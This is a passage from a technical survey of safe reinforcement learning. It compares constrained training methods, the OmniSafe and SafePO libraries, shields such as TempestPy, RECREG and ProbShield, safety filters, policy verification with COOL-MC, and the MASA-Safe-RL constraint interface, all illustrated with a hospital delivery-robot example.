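Spoor and colleagues ran the most extensive of these studies, with 2,480 OmniSafe training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per multiplier. This gave a curve of the reward available at each level of cost. At two budgets per task, they then compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value taken from the earlier runs, the ordinary update, and a PID controller.

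No method was consistently best. Among methods whose average cost stayed within the budget, the ordinary update earned the most reward in 7 of the 16 settings, PID in 6 and the fixed value in 2. In the remaining setting, all three exceeded the budget. PID exceeded the budget in 7 settings, and in the goal task with a budget of 10, its average cost was 27. The ordinary update exceeded the budget in 4 settings, each time by less than 3.

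This is weak evidence against PID control because Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that K_P, exceeding the budget by 35 adds only 0.0035 to the multiplier through the proportional term, and the multiplier starts at 1. Stooke and colleagues had used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common one in practice and say that others need testing.

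The curves also show that the same budget can be strict in one task and lenient in another. For the Point robot moving in a circle, reward falls steeply once the budget drops below about 20, and raising it above that brings little gain. For a one-legged hopping robot under a speed limit, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every algorithm at several budgets, such as 5, 200 and 400 for the hopper.

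Results varied widely between seeds, so a method that meets the budget on average can still produce individual policies that exceed it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than the one they need. In their documentation, OmniSafe's developers describe the Lagrangian method as a way to turn an unsafe algorithm into a safe one, but warn that it does not work on every task. They add that a high starting multiplier or step size can reduce the agent's reward, while low values can lead to violations.

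### Limiting each change to the policy

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep every new policy within the budget, whereas Lagrangian methods respond after a policy has exceeded it. CPO builds on TRPO, which limits how far one update may change the probabilities of the agent's actions. Within this limit, known as the trust region, data from the old policy can be used to predict the new policy's reward and cost fairly well, with a mathematical bound on the error. CPO searches the trust region for policies whose predicted cost is within the budget and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. If it finds none, it takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores reward.

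In theory, every policy CPO produces during training nearly satisfies the budget, not only the final one. This guarantee weakens with neural networks because CPO cannot solve its optimization problem exactly. As Ji and colleagues explain, it relies on approximations and has to invert a very large matrix, which can lead to bad updates. In effect, CPO replaces the curved relation between the network's parameters and the cost with a straight line. If the budget is 25 and the current cost is 24, CPO accepts an update with a predicted rise of 1, but the true rise may be 4, which puts the new policy over the budget. CPO also estimates the cost from a limited number of episodes. In the Safety Gym experiments, it went well over the budget.

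FOCOPS avoids the matrix. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes it as solving almost the same problem in two stages. FOCOPS first computes the ideal action probabilities, regardless of whether the network can produce them, then fits the network to them as closely as it can. The fitted network may exceed the budget even if the ideal policy meets it. CUP, another algorithm in both libraries, also separates improvement from correction, and projects each update back into the set of policies that it predicts to be within the budget.

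### Penalising only the excess

P3O, short for penalised proximal policy optimisation, returns to penalties but applies them only to cost above the budget. Each crossing saves the delivery robot enough time to earn 2 more points when parcels are worth 4. If the penalty is 3 points for each crossing beyond the fourth, the robot gains 2 points from each of the first four and loses 1 point on every later one. Its best policy is to cross exactly 4 times, which earns 48 points. With an ordinary penalty, no weight would make this the only best policy.

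In theory, any weight above the ideal multiplier gives the right answer, so the designer does not need to know the ideal value exactly. The weight still has to be high enough. When parcels are worth 10 points, each crossing gains 5, so with a penalty of 3 the robot would again cross 20 times. According to Wagner and colleagues, P3O raises its weight steadily during training up to a fixed ceiling, and a ceiling below the ideal value does not enforce the budget. In practice, a very high ceiling can also cause problems, because the penalty starts abruptly at the budget and random error in the measured cost can switch a large penalty on or off.

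IPO, which OmniSafe also offers, uses a penalty that grows without limit as the cost approaches the budget from below. Stooke and colleagues object that the penalty gives slightly suboptimal policies and usually requires a policy already within the budget, which an untrained agent rarely has.

### Showing the agent what is left

A robot that has used up its budget of 4 crossings should take the dry route for the rest of the shift. An ordinary policy cannot do this because its observations don't include how many crossings the robot has already made. Sauté, which Aivar Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the remaining budget to the agent's state. Once the budget runs out, Sauté replaces the reward with a large penalty.

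Sauté aims to keep every episode within the budget with probability one, not only the average, which would rule out the robot that crosses 20 times on one shift in five. In principle, a policy that maximises the new reward stays within the budget whenever that is possible and the penalty is severe enough, but a neural network trained on a limited number of episodes only approximates that policy. In the results accompanying OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the PPO version of Sauté had an average cost of about 52 in one button task, against a budget of 25. Simmer, a later method from the same researchers, also tracks the remaining budget but varies the total budget during training.

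OmniSafe also has a blunter method that ends the episode when the budget runs out. With this method, the average cost in several tasks was exactly 25.00 with no variation, which suggests that every test episode ended at the limit. The average is therefore little evidence of how cautious the policy is. A robot working in a hospital would need a mechanism that stops it after the last permitted crossing to have the same protection.

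### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO, which needs no multiplier, takes a step to lower cost when the estimated cost is over the budget and a step to raise reward otherwise. The delivery robot would practise avoiding the wet floor until it averaged about 4 crossings, then practise delivering parcels until the average went over the budget again.

Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan presented CRPO in 2021 with a guarantee that training converges, but this does not prevent violations during training. With neural networks, CRPO also chooses each step using a noisy cost estimate, so it may try to raise reward when the true cost is too high. Wagner and colleagues report that CRPO tends to oscillate between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost. If violations are frequent, they add, nearly all the steps go to lowering cost and the agent learns little of the task. A variant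 called PCRPO makes the switch less abrupt by averaging the two update directions and removing the parts that conflict.

Wagner and colleagues say they left CRPO out of their experiments because its code is not public, but *OmniSafe* lists an implementation under the name OnCRPO.

### From a configuration to a trained policy

OmniSafe is meant to be a common foundation for research on safe reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released four algorithms with Safety Gym in 2019 but did not maintain the code, which depended on a version of the TensorFlow software that became obsolete. OmniSafe's stated aims are modular code, fast parallel training, reproducible results, and documentation that newcomers can follow. Its developers test the code automatically and have compared its basic algorithms with those of two other libraries.

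Data pass through the library in a loop:

1. Several copies of the environment run at once and produce observations, rewards and costs.
2. An environment wrapper monitors them and restarts finished episodes.
3. An adapter arranges the data in the form that the algorithm needs.
4. The learner updates the policy.
5. An action wrapper translates the policy's output into commands for the environment.

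A user can change the definition of the problem by swapping one adapter for another, for example to turn an ordinary CMDP into the Sauté version, and most of the code stays the same. The 2023 description of the library lists 33 algorithms.

| Family | What the agent learns from | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Episodes from the current policy | PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, RCPO, PDO, CPPO-PID, TRPO-PID, CPO, PCPO, CUP, FOCOPS, IPO, P3O, OnCRPO |
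| Off-policy | Stored experience from earlier policies as well | SAC-Lag, DDPG-Lag, TD3-Lag |
| Model-based | A learned model of the environment | SafeLOOP, CCEPETS, RCEPETS, LA-MBDA, CAPPETS, SMBPO, MBPPO-Lag |
| Offline | A fixed set of recorded data | BCQLag, C-CRR, VAE-BC, COptiDICE |
| Changed problem | Episodes with an altered state or ending | PPO and TRPO versions of Sauté, Simmer and early termination |

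Offline methods train the agent on recorded data rather than through trial and error, so it causes no new violations while it learns. Its behaviour afterwards depends on how well the data cover the situations it meets.

A user starts a run by naming an algorithm and an environment. The library supplies default settings, which the user can override in a file, on the command line or in Python. The following code trains PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, using the values from the worked example:

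```python
import omnisafe

cfgs = {
    "train_cfgs": {"total_steps": 10_000_000},
    "algo_cfgs": {"steps_per_epoch": 20_000},
    "lagrange_cfgs": {
        "cost_limit": 25.0,                  # the budget
        "lagrangian_multiplier_init": 0.5,
        "lambda_lr": 0.01,                   # the step size
    },
}
agent = omnisafe.Agent("PPOLag", "SafetyPointGoal1-v0", custom_cfgs=cfgs)
agent.learn()
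```

The run has 500 rounds of 20,000 steps. An episode in this environment lasts 1,000 steps, so the algorithm measures cost over only 20 episodes each time before it adjusts the multiplier. In each round, `learn` collects the episodes, adjusts the multiplier, and updates the policy and two other networks, which predict future reward and cost. A separate setting selects the optimiser for the multiplier, and the simple formula is exact only if that optimiser takes plain gradient steps.

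OmniSafe saves the policy at intervals, and an evaluation tool can load a saved copy and run it in new episodes. Another tool repeats training across combinations of algorithms, environments and seeds. Neither tool certifies that the policy is safe. Setting `cost_limit` to 25 gives the algorithm a target, but the user has to check the measured cost to learn whether the policy meets it.

SafePO instead puts each algorithm in its own file. A researcher can read CPO from start to finish without tracing it through shared modules, which makes it easier to check or modify. The drawback is that a correction to code that several algorithms share may have to be repeated in each file. SafePO also includes algorithms for several agents that act together, each with its own budgets.

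### When the budget is zero

No positive budget makes sense for a collision with a patient, so the budget d in the Lagrangian update would have to be 0. But the measured cost can never fall below 0, so the multiplier can only rise, as Wagner and colleagues point out. The agent behaves unsafely for a long time if the multiplier starts low, and a multiplier that becomes too high never comes down.

CPO has a different weakness when the budget is zero, which Wagner and colleagues illustrate with a small example. An agent earns reward by entering a room where one action is safe and another sometimes has a cost. The best policy enters and always takes the safe action. But an untrained agent sometimes takes the dangerous one, so entering more often would raise its expected cost. CPO therefore never makes entry more likely, and the agent learns to avoid the room instead of learning to take the safe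 action inside it.

SB-TRPO requires less safety progress at each update than CPO's recovery step. It estimates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires only a fraction of it, called the safety bias β. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 12, CPO's recovery step would aim for the full reduction of 8. With β at 0.75, SB-TRPO requires a reduction of 6 and uses the remaining freedom to pursue reward. In practice, it computes one step to increase reward and one to reduce cost, then takes a weighted average of the two. If the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 8, weights of 20% and 80% give the required reduction of 6.

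Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to the lowest possible cost and, for β below 1, to the best reward available at that cost. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions. For neural networks, they prove only that a small enough step lowers the cost if the gradients are exact. The same step also raises reward if the two goals do not conflict at that point.

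SB-TRPO was tested on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, against ten algorithms from SafePO with a budget of zero. In the circle task and the two speed-limit tasks, at least 98% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violation. In the four harder tasks, which involve reaching goals or pushing a box, the share was between 66% and 79%. CPO was safer when the Point robot had to reach goals, with 86% of episodes free of violations compared with 68% for SB-TRPO, but CPO's average reward was negative.

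The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO, because the other algorithms ran with SafePO's default settings and, as Wagner and colleagues say, mostly target positive budgets. In a second test with a budget of 15, the other algorithms were less safe and gained at most modestly in reward. SB-TRPO's average cost in the two goal tasks was still 18, which is within the usual budget of 25 but far from zero. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect all these methods, and recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate once the agent is in use.

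## How do libraries stop unsafe actions as they are chosen?

Training methods make unsafe actions rarer, but a policy trained on noisy cost estimates will still propose some. Several libraries therefore place a check between the policy and the environment. In the delivery robot's code, the check runs just before `step` carries out an action, and it can stay in place after training ends.

### Masking, replacement and projection

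*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, distinguishes three ways to correct an action, including masking and replacement. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the robot's policy gives driving forward a probability of 0.5, turning left 0.3 and waiting 0.2. If driving forward is unsafe, masking sets its probability to 0 and raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Replacement lets the policy choose any action, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action such as braking.

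Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, which makes sense when actions are quantities such as speeds. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from the top of a staircase and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. From a speed of v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it can stop in time from any speed up to about 1.41 metres per second. If the policy proposes 1.6, projection reduces the speed to 1.41.

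The corrected action lies on the border of what is safe. Rounding the speed up to 1.42 would carry the robot 8 millimetres past the edge. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that such small numerical errors can cause unsafe actions, and suggests projecting to a point inside the safe set, at a margin that the algorithm learns. Replacement did best of the three approaches in the survey's benchmark, but the survey says the field needs common benchmarks before anyone can decide which approach best suits a task.

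### From a model to a shield

All three corrections require knowing which actions are unsafe. A formula for braking distance was enough at the staircase, but many dangers depend on chance and appear only several steps later. A shield uses a model of the environment to predict these dangers. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to Gymnasium environments. It extends Tempest, an older tool whose output users had to parse and link to their training code by hand. Tempest uses Storm, a probabilistic model checker (software that calculates how likely an event is in a mathematical model).

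The user first describes the environment in the PRISM modelling language, keeping only what matters for safety. The number of parcels on board affects the robot's reward but not its chance of falling, so the model omits it. Suppose the robot has three ways past the staircase. Action A crosses the wet landing, B takes the dry corridor, and C keeps to the wall of the landing. A small model could look like this:

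```
mdp
module robot
  // 0 start, 1 far side, 2 corridor, 3 edge of stairs, 4 fallen, 5 arrived
  pos : [0..5] init 0;
  [A]   pos=0 -> 0.1:(pos'=4) + 0.9:(pos'=1);
  [B]   pos=0 -> 1:(pos'=2);
  [C]   pos=0 -> 0.95:(pos'=1) + 0.05:(pos'=3);
  [go]  pos=1 -> 0.02:(pos'=4) + 0.98:(pos'=5);
  [go]  pos=2 -> 0.01:(pos'=4) + 0.99:(pos'=5);
  [go]  pos=3 -> 0.2:(pos'=4) + 0.8:(pos'=5);
  [end] pos>=4 -> true;
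endmodule
label "unsafe" = pos=4;
```

Each line in square brackets names an action, the place where it is available, and the probability of each outcome. The line for A, for example, gives a 0.1 chance of falling and a 0.9 chance of reaching the far side. The user then supplies a safety property and a threshold:

```python
factory = ShieldFactory(
    model="staircase.prism",
    property='Pmin=? [ F "unsafe" ]',
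)
shield = factory.build(ShieldConfig(threshold=0.05))
```

The property specifies the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state. Writing `F<=15` instead of `F` would count only the next 15 steps. TempestPy uses these probabilities to compute the risk of every action in every state, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on.

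| Action | Calculation | Risk | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the landing | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 | 0.118 | Blocked | Blocked |
| B, dry corridor | 1 × 0.01 | 0.010 | Allowed | Allowed as fallback |
| C, along the wall | 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.029 | Allowed | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.001, no action qualifies. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and the shield falls back to B, the least unsafe action. The robot therefore runs ten times the risk the designer specified.

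The calculation can take a long time, so TempestPy performs it once, before training, and stores the results. During training, the shield only has to look up the current state. The robot's sensors report coordinates, however, while the model contains only the variable `pos`. The user bridges the two with a translation function, which returns a value for each variable in the model:

```python
def translate(obs):
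    return {"pos": zone(obs["x"], obs["y"])}
```

Here `zone` stands for the user's own code that divides the floor plan into the model's six positions. A mistake in that code can make a correct shield fail. If `zone` places the robot in the corridor when it is on the landing, the shield looks up the risks for the wrong position.

### Before or after the policy chooses

TempestPy has one wrapper that acts before the agent chooses an action and another that acts after. The first, `PreShieldWrapper`, masks actions, so with a threshold of 0.05 the robot can choose only between B and C. The training algorithm has to accept a mask, which ordinary PPO does not.

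`PostShieldWrapper` replaces blocked actions and works with any algorithm. The user chooses the replacement, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the permitted action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action to which the agent assigns the highest expected reward. The last option changes the learned behaviour least.

Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that replacing actions can mislead the learning algorithm. Suppose the robot proposes action A, but the shield carries out action B. When the robot arrives safely and receives its reward, the algorithm credits A, so the robot may propose A more often. If the hospital later removes the shield, the robot will drive across the wet landing.

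Goodall and Belardinelli's (2026) shielding method, *RECREG*, which they tested with the MASA library, corrects this by updating the agent's estimates for both actions. The rejected action receives a value of zero, and the executed action receives credit for what happened. Their proof that learning converges assumes that rewards are never negative. If every parcel trip had a negative reward, a value of zero would make the rejected action look like the best one.

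### Lava, ice and a patrolling adversary

The main task TempestPy leaves to the user is writing the model, which requires knowledge of PRISM that many reinforcement learning practitioners lack. Pranger and Könighofer therefore released MiniGridSafe, an extension of the popular MiniGrid library of grid worlds. It adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other actors that patrol, wander or follow the agent. MiniGridSafe generates the PRISM model from the environment's definition, so the user doesn't have to write a model or a translation function.

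If a grid contains other actors, the generated model is a game in which those actors always make the move that is worst for the agent. A shield computed from this game protects the agent whatever the others do. The shield may be more cautious than necessary when, for example, an actor follows a fixed patrol.

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in two of these grids and averaged five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent had to pass lava on slippery tiles, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction a tile tilted. It earned 1 point at the goal and lost 1 in the lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents reached high reward early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

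In the second grid, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal, and the shield's threshold was 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low. The shield improved performance as well as safety because the agent did not have to learn by trial and error which moves would get it caught.

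Pranger and Könighofer present these results as learning curves, without a table of accident counts. The conditions also favoured the shield. The generated models matched the environments exactly, and the shield was compared only with ordinary PPO, for which the lost point was the only signal of danger. A constrained algorithm such as PPO-Lagrangian would have been a harder test.

The grids also had to be small, because Tempest currently lists every state of the model separately. A robot with four headings on a floor of 100 by 100 cells has 40,000 possible states, and adding one trolley that can stand on any cell raises that to 400 million. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use symbolic model checking, which represents many states together. They also plan to generate models for two more libraries, Isaac Lab for robotics and PettingZoo for multiple agents.

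### Twenty small risks

Pranger and Könighofer write that a TempestPy shield provably enforces its threshold. They define the threshold for each decision separately, so it does not necessarily limit the risk over a whole episode.

Suppose the robot meets 20 puddles in a shift. Crossing a puddle causes a fall 5% of the time, and going round it never does. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows the first crossing because it calculates the risk as if the robot will go round the other 19 puddles. But the shield does not make the robot go round them, and it allows each later crossing for the same reason. A robot that crosses all 20 puddles avoids falling with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so it falls in about 64% of shifts.

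This gap disappears when the threshold is 0, as in the adversary test. If the agent starts in a state with no risk and never takes a risky action, the whole episode is free of risk.

If the limit is above zero, the designer can divide the permitted risk among the steps. With 20 decisions and a limit of 5%, an equal split would give each decision a threshold of 0.0025. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a scheme of this kind limits the episode's risk if a backup policy is safe enough from every starting state. They also call an equal split overly conservative in most cases. In the example, it would prevent the robot from crossing any puddle, although one crossing per shift would stay within the limit.

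### Limiting the risk of a whole episode

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study this gap in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They begin with earlier shields that limit how much riskier an action may be than the safest alternative, and show that these shields guarantee nothing about the episode as a whole. TempestPy uses an absolute threshold instead, but both kinds of shield judge each decision on its own.

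They also prove that no shield can have every property a designer would want. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to the east or the west staircase with equal probability. Each staircase has a ramp, which is safe, and a ledge, from which the robot always falls. The designer accepts a 50% chance of a fall. A policy that takes the ledge only on the east staircase meets this limit, as does one that takes it only on the west, but a robot that takes the ledge on both always falls.

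A shield cannot both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. When the robot approaches the east ledge, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the west. If the shield allows both ledges, it permits the policy that always fails. If it blocks either ledge, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues construct a shield for each side of this choice. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations the shield cannot observe. It adds up the extra risk taken so far and permits only the safest actions once the total would exceed the limit. In the puddle example, it allows one crossing and blocks the next. But at the staircases it allows both ledges, because the robot reaches each one half the time and the shield therefore counts each as a risk of only 0.5. The pessimistic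 shield assumes the worst about everything it cannot observe. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield, which permits only the safest actions available.

A third method builds a less restrictive shield from recorded decisions. It starts with only the safest actions and goes through the records one at a time, adding a decision only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit has a failure probability within the limit. At the staircases, it would allow whichever ledge came first in the records and block the other. The offline version uses an existing log. The online version starts without data and updates the shield only between episodes, because mid-episode updates can let unsafe policies through.

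The table gives results for agents that pursue reward and disregard safety. The first number in each cell is the probability of failure, and the percentage is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The relative shield limits the increase in risk to a fixed amount.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical | Relative | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
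| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

In the first two tasks, the relative shield allowed everything and so had no effect. In the third, it allowed more choices than the online and offline shields while staying within the limit, but nothing guaranteed this result.

The online and offline shields close the gap between step risk and episode risk, as long as the model is fully known. They need more computation and data than TempestPy's lookup. Across the four test models, the online shield processed 700 to 1,800 queries per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its least restrictive form after 40,000 recorded steps. In the smaller drone task, the online shield was no more permissive than the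 classical one when the agent chose actions at random. The largest model had about 87,000 states. The code is a research prototype separate from TempestPy.

Another solution limits the total risk the agent may take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) introduced one such method, now known as ProbShield, which adds information about risk to the agent's state and restricts its actions accordingly. If the safety-relevant part of the model is known, ProbShield guarantees that the agent stays within the limit during and after training.

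The probability of failing now, plus the average budget left for the future, must not exceed the current budget. Suppose the robot starts a shift with a budget of 0.10, and each puddle crossing has a 0.05 probability of a fall. The first crossing leaves 0.05, which is shared among the 95% of shifts that continue, so each has a budget of 0.0526. After a second crossing the budget is about 0.003, too little for a third. The probability of a fall over two crossings is 0.0975, just within the limit. Sauté, the training method described earlier, also adds a remaining budget to the agent's state, but enforces it only through a large penalty.

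ProbShield lets the agent decide how to divide its budget among the possible next states, which makes its choices more complicated. RECREG's simpler rule subtracts only the immediate risk at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two on four small tasks, giving both full knowledge of the probabilities. RECREG earned more reward in all four. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one task, by no more than about one margin of error. RECREG kept 95.1% of media-streaming episodes safe against a target of 96%, and ProbShield kept 98.5% safe against a target of 99% in a grid world with coloured bombs.

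### When the model is unknown or wrong

These guarantees apply to the model, which may differ from reality. In the staircase example, the probability in the model that action C takes the robot to the edge of the stairs is 0.05. If the true probability is 0.2, the risk of C is 0.056 rather than 0.029. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 should then block C, but will still allow it.

Estimating the probabilities from data introduces another error. If a robot crosses a patch of floor 20 times without slipping, the simplest estimate is that it never slips, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of slipping runs from 0 to about 17%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from such intervals. The shield carries a risk budget from step to step, as ProbShield does, but assumes that every unknown probability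 takes the worst value in its interval. The risk limit holds in the real environment if all the intervals contain the true values, and the experiments use intervals that have at least a 95% chance of all doing so.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared this robust shield with one built on simple estimates, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a bomb-filled grid and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The simple shield earned high reward but often broke the safety limit when it had few or a moderate number of samples. The robust shield kept to the limit but was overcautious with few samples. In a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the target.

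The evidence comes from only three seeds, with 15 evaluation episodes per safety estimate, which is too few to detect rare failures reliably. The method also needs samples from a simulator or earlier records, so it does not make collecting that data safe. No number of samples can prove that an event is impossible, so the designer has to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each one.

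In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study the case where the possible transitions are known but the agent learns their probabilities as it explores. They have to decide when to recompute the shield and how much exploration to allow while the estimates are still poor. A cautious shield keeps the robot off the landing, which prevents it from learning how slippery the landing is.

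RECREG also has two modes for unknown environments. One estimates the transition probabilities and checks actions against them, and the other learns the risk of each action directly. The guarantee for the first mode applies only after many visits to every combination of state and action. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, it would require 100 million visits to each, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case condition, and across ten seeds RECREG nearly always reached its safety target in small environments. Most of the shortfalls occurred in the larger ones.

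For environments with too many states to list, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural-network model of the environment. They tested it on the Atari game Seaquest with rules such as returning to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent earned more reward than the three methods they compared it with and seldom broke the rules, but any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

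*ProSh* (2025) also works without a known model. It pairs each state with the discounted cost that the agent is still allowed to incur on average, so it enforces a cost budget rather than a limit on the probability of failure. Its guarantees are approximate.

### Safety filters for continuous actions

A robot's speed and steering angle vary continuously, so a library cannot list every state and action as Tempest does. Control engineers use safety filters, which let a learned policy act as long as a trusted backup controller could still keep the system safe. At the staircase, the filter accepts a proposed speed if the backup controller could still stop the robot before the edge. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes.

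The filter needs an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves once the backup controller has taken over. For the robot, standing still on dry floor would be such a set. A state is recoverable if, after one action from the learned policy, the backup controller can return the system to the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state. The safety argument then depends on the backup controller, which can be simple enough to analyse, so the learned policy can be any neural network.

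*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes two established approaches. Model predictive shielding predicts the path ahead to check whether the agent can recover, but it assumes that the environment is known and free of randomness. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the safe region and offers strong guarantees, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. At 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs a trillion.

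Goodall and Belardinelli's own filter uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, to learn how the system moves. For each of the next few steps, it predicts a region that should contain the system under the backup controller. It accepts an action only if every region is safe and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Each check has a small permitted error, 0.00001 in the experiments, and the risk over an episode is at most the sum of these errors.

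After training, the filter prevented all measured violations in every task, with five runs per task. This safety greatly reduced the score in a pole-balancing task that rewarded speed. The filtered agent scored 30.7 points, while PPO-Lagrangian scored 171 but was safe only 81% of the time. In an obstacle course, the filtered agent scored 22.9 points, while PPO-Lagrangian scored 34.2 but was never safe.

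Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its uncertainty. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, the method also requires a backup controller and its invariant set from the start. Goodall and Belardinelli gave model predictive shielding a different advantage in the comparison by supplying the exact equations of motion and removing the noise.

*safe-control-gym* (2021) presents an open-source suite for comparing controllers of this kind with reinforcement learning. It simulates a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor that moves in one or two dimensions. The tasks are to hold a position or follow a path. An ordinary Gymnasium environment only returns the result of each action, but safe-control-gym also lets a controller query the equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form. A filter could use such equations to calculate braking distances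 in advance.

Users can also add disturbances to physical properties such as mass, and they can repeat the same disturbance for every method. For example, they could give a filter the equations for an empty delivery robot and test it on a loaded one, which takes longer to stop. Because of these options, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) judges the suite better than Safety Gym for research on moving policies from simulation to real robots.

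### Checking a finished policy

A model checker can also examine a policy after training without changing any of its actions. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) trains agents on models written for Storm and then verifies the resulting neural networks. As it builds the model for verification, it runs the network on each state to find the action it would choose. Storm then calculates how likely the policy is to fail.

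For a given policy, this calculation covers the whole episode. For the robot that crosses all 20 puddles, it would return a risk of 64%, although the shield approved every crossing. A developer could use verification this way to measure how much risk a per-decision threshold still allows. COOL-MC can also compute bounds on the risk of permissive policies, which allow several actions in a state. In the staircase model, a policy that permits both B and C has a risk between 0.010 and 0.029.

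*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to policies for treating sepsis in intensive care, using a model small enough for Storm or PRISM to check directly. COOL-MC still helped by labelling hundreds of numbered states with their clinical meaning, so the researchers could ask about medical conditions without annotating each state by hand. They also removed the policy's inputs one at a time and recalculated the patient's chance of survival. The input whose removal lowered that chance most was also the most important in 93.4% of states by a second measure.

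## How is a prototype library designed, released and maintained?

Users state a safety limit as a cost budget in OmniSafe and as a probability of reaching an unsafe state in TempestPy, so a researcher comparing the two on one task has to describe the same danger twice, in different code. MASA-Safe-RL, a prototype from Imperial College London, gives such limits a common interface. Goodall, Adalat and colleagues (2025) describe it as a set of shared constraints and environments built on Gymnasium, still in "very early stage development".

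### Four goals and three pieces of code

The developers of MASA state four design goals:

- Decouple safety from the environment's dynamics. The code that moves the delivery robot contains no safety rules, so the hospital can change the rules without touching the simulator.
- Standardise safety signals across methods, so that every training algorithm reads them from the same place.
- Support both simple and expressive constraints, from a running total of crossings to rules about the order of events.
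- Integrate cleanly with Gymnasium and with reinforcement learning libraries.

Three pieces of code carry out this plan. The labelling function turns observations into labels, and the cost function turns labels into costs. The constraint is a monitor that keeps state between steps. It resets at the start of each episode, receives the labels after every step, and reports figures for the step and for the episode.

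The developers deliberately designed the first two pieces without memory. According to MASA-Safe-RL's *Cost Function*, a cost depends only on the labels that hold at the current step. Anything that depends on earlier steps belongs in the constraint.

### "Never enter the wet zone twice"

Suppose the hospital allows one visit to the wet zone per shift but not a second. A cost function alone cannot express this rule, because both visits are labelled "wet" and the function would return the same number each time.

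MASA handles such rules with a finite automaton, a set of numbered states with conditions for moving between them. This rule needs four states. In state 0 the robot has not yet visited the zone, in state 1 it is in the zone for the first time, in state 2 it has left, and in state 3 it has entered it again.

```python
from masa.common.ltl import Atom, DFA, Neg

wet = Atom("wet")
dfa = DFA([0, 1, 2, 3], 0, [3])   # states, start, violations
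dfa.add_edge(0, 1, wet)           # first entry
dfa.add_edge(1, 2, Neg(wet))      # the robot leaves
dfa.add_edge(2, 3, wet)           # second entry
```

The condition `wet` is true when the label is present, and `Neg(wet)` is true when the label is absent. The table shows a robot that enters the zone, stays for a second step, leaves and comes back.

| Moment | Labels | State before | State after | Cost |
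|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | wet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | wet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 3 | none | 1 | 2 | 0 |
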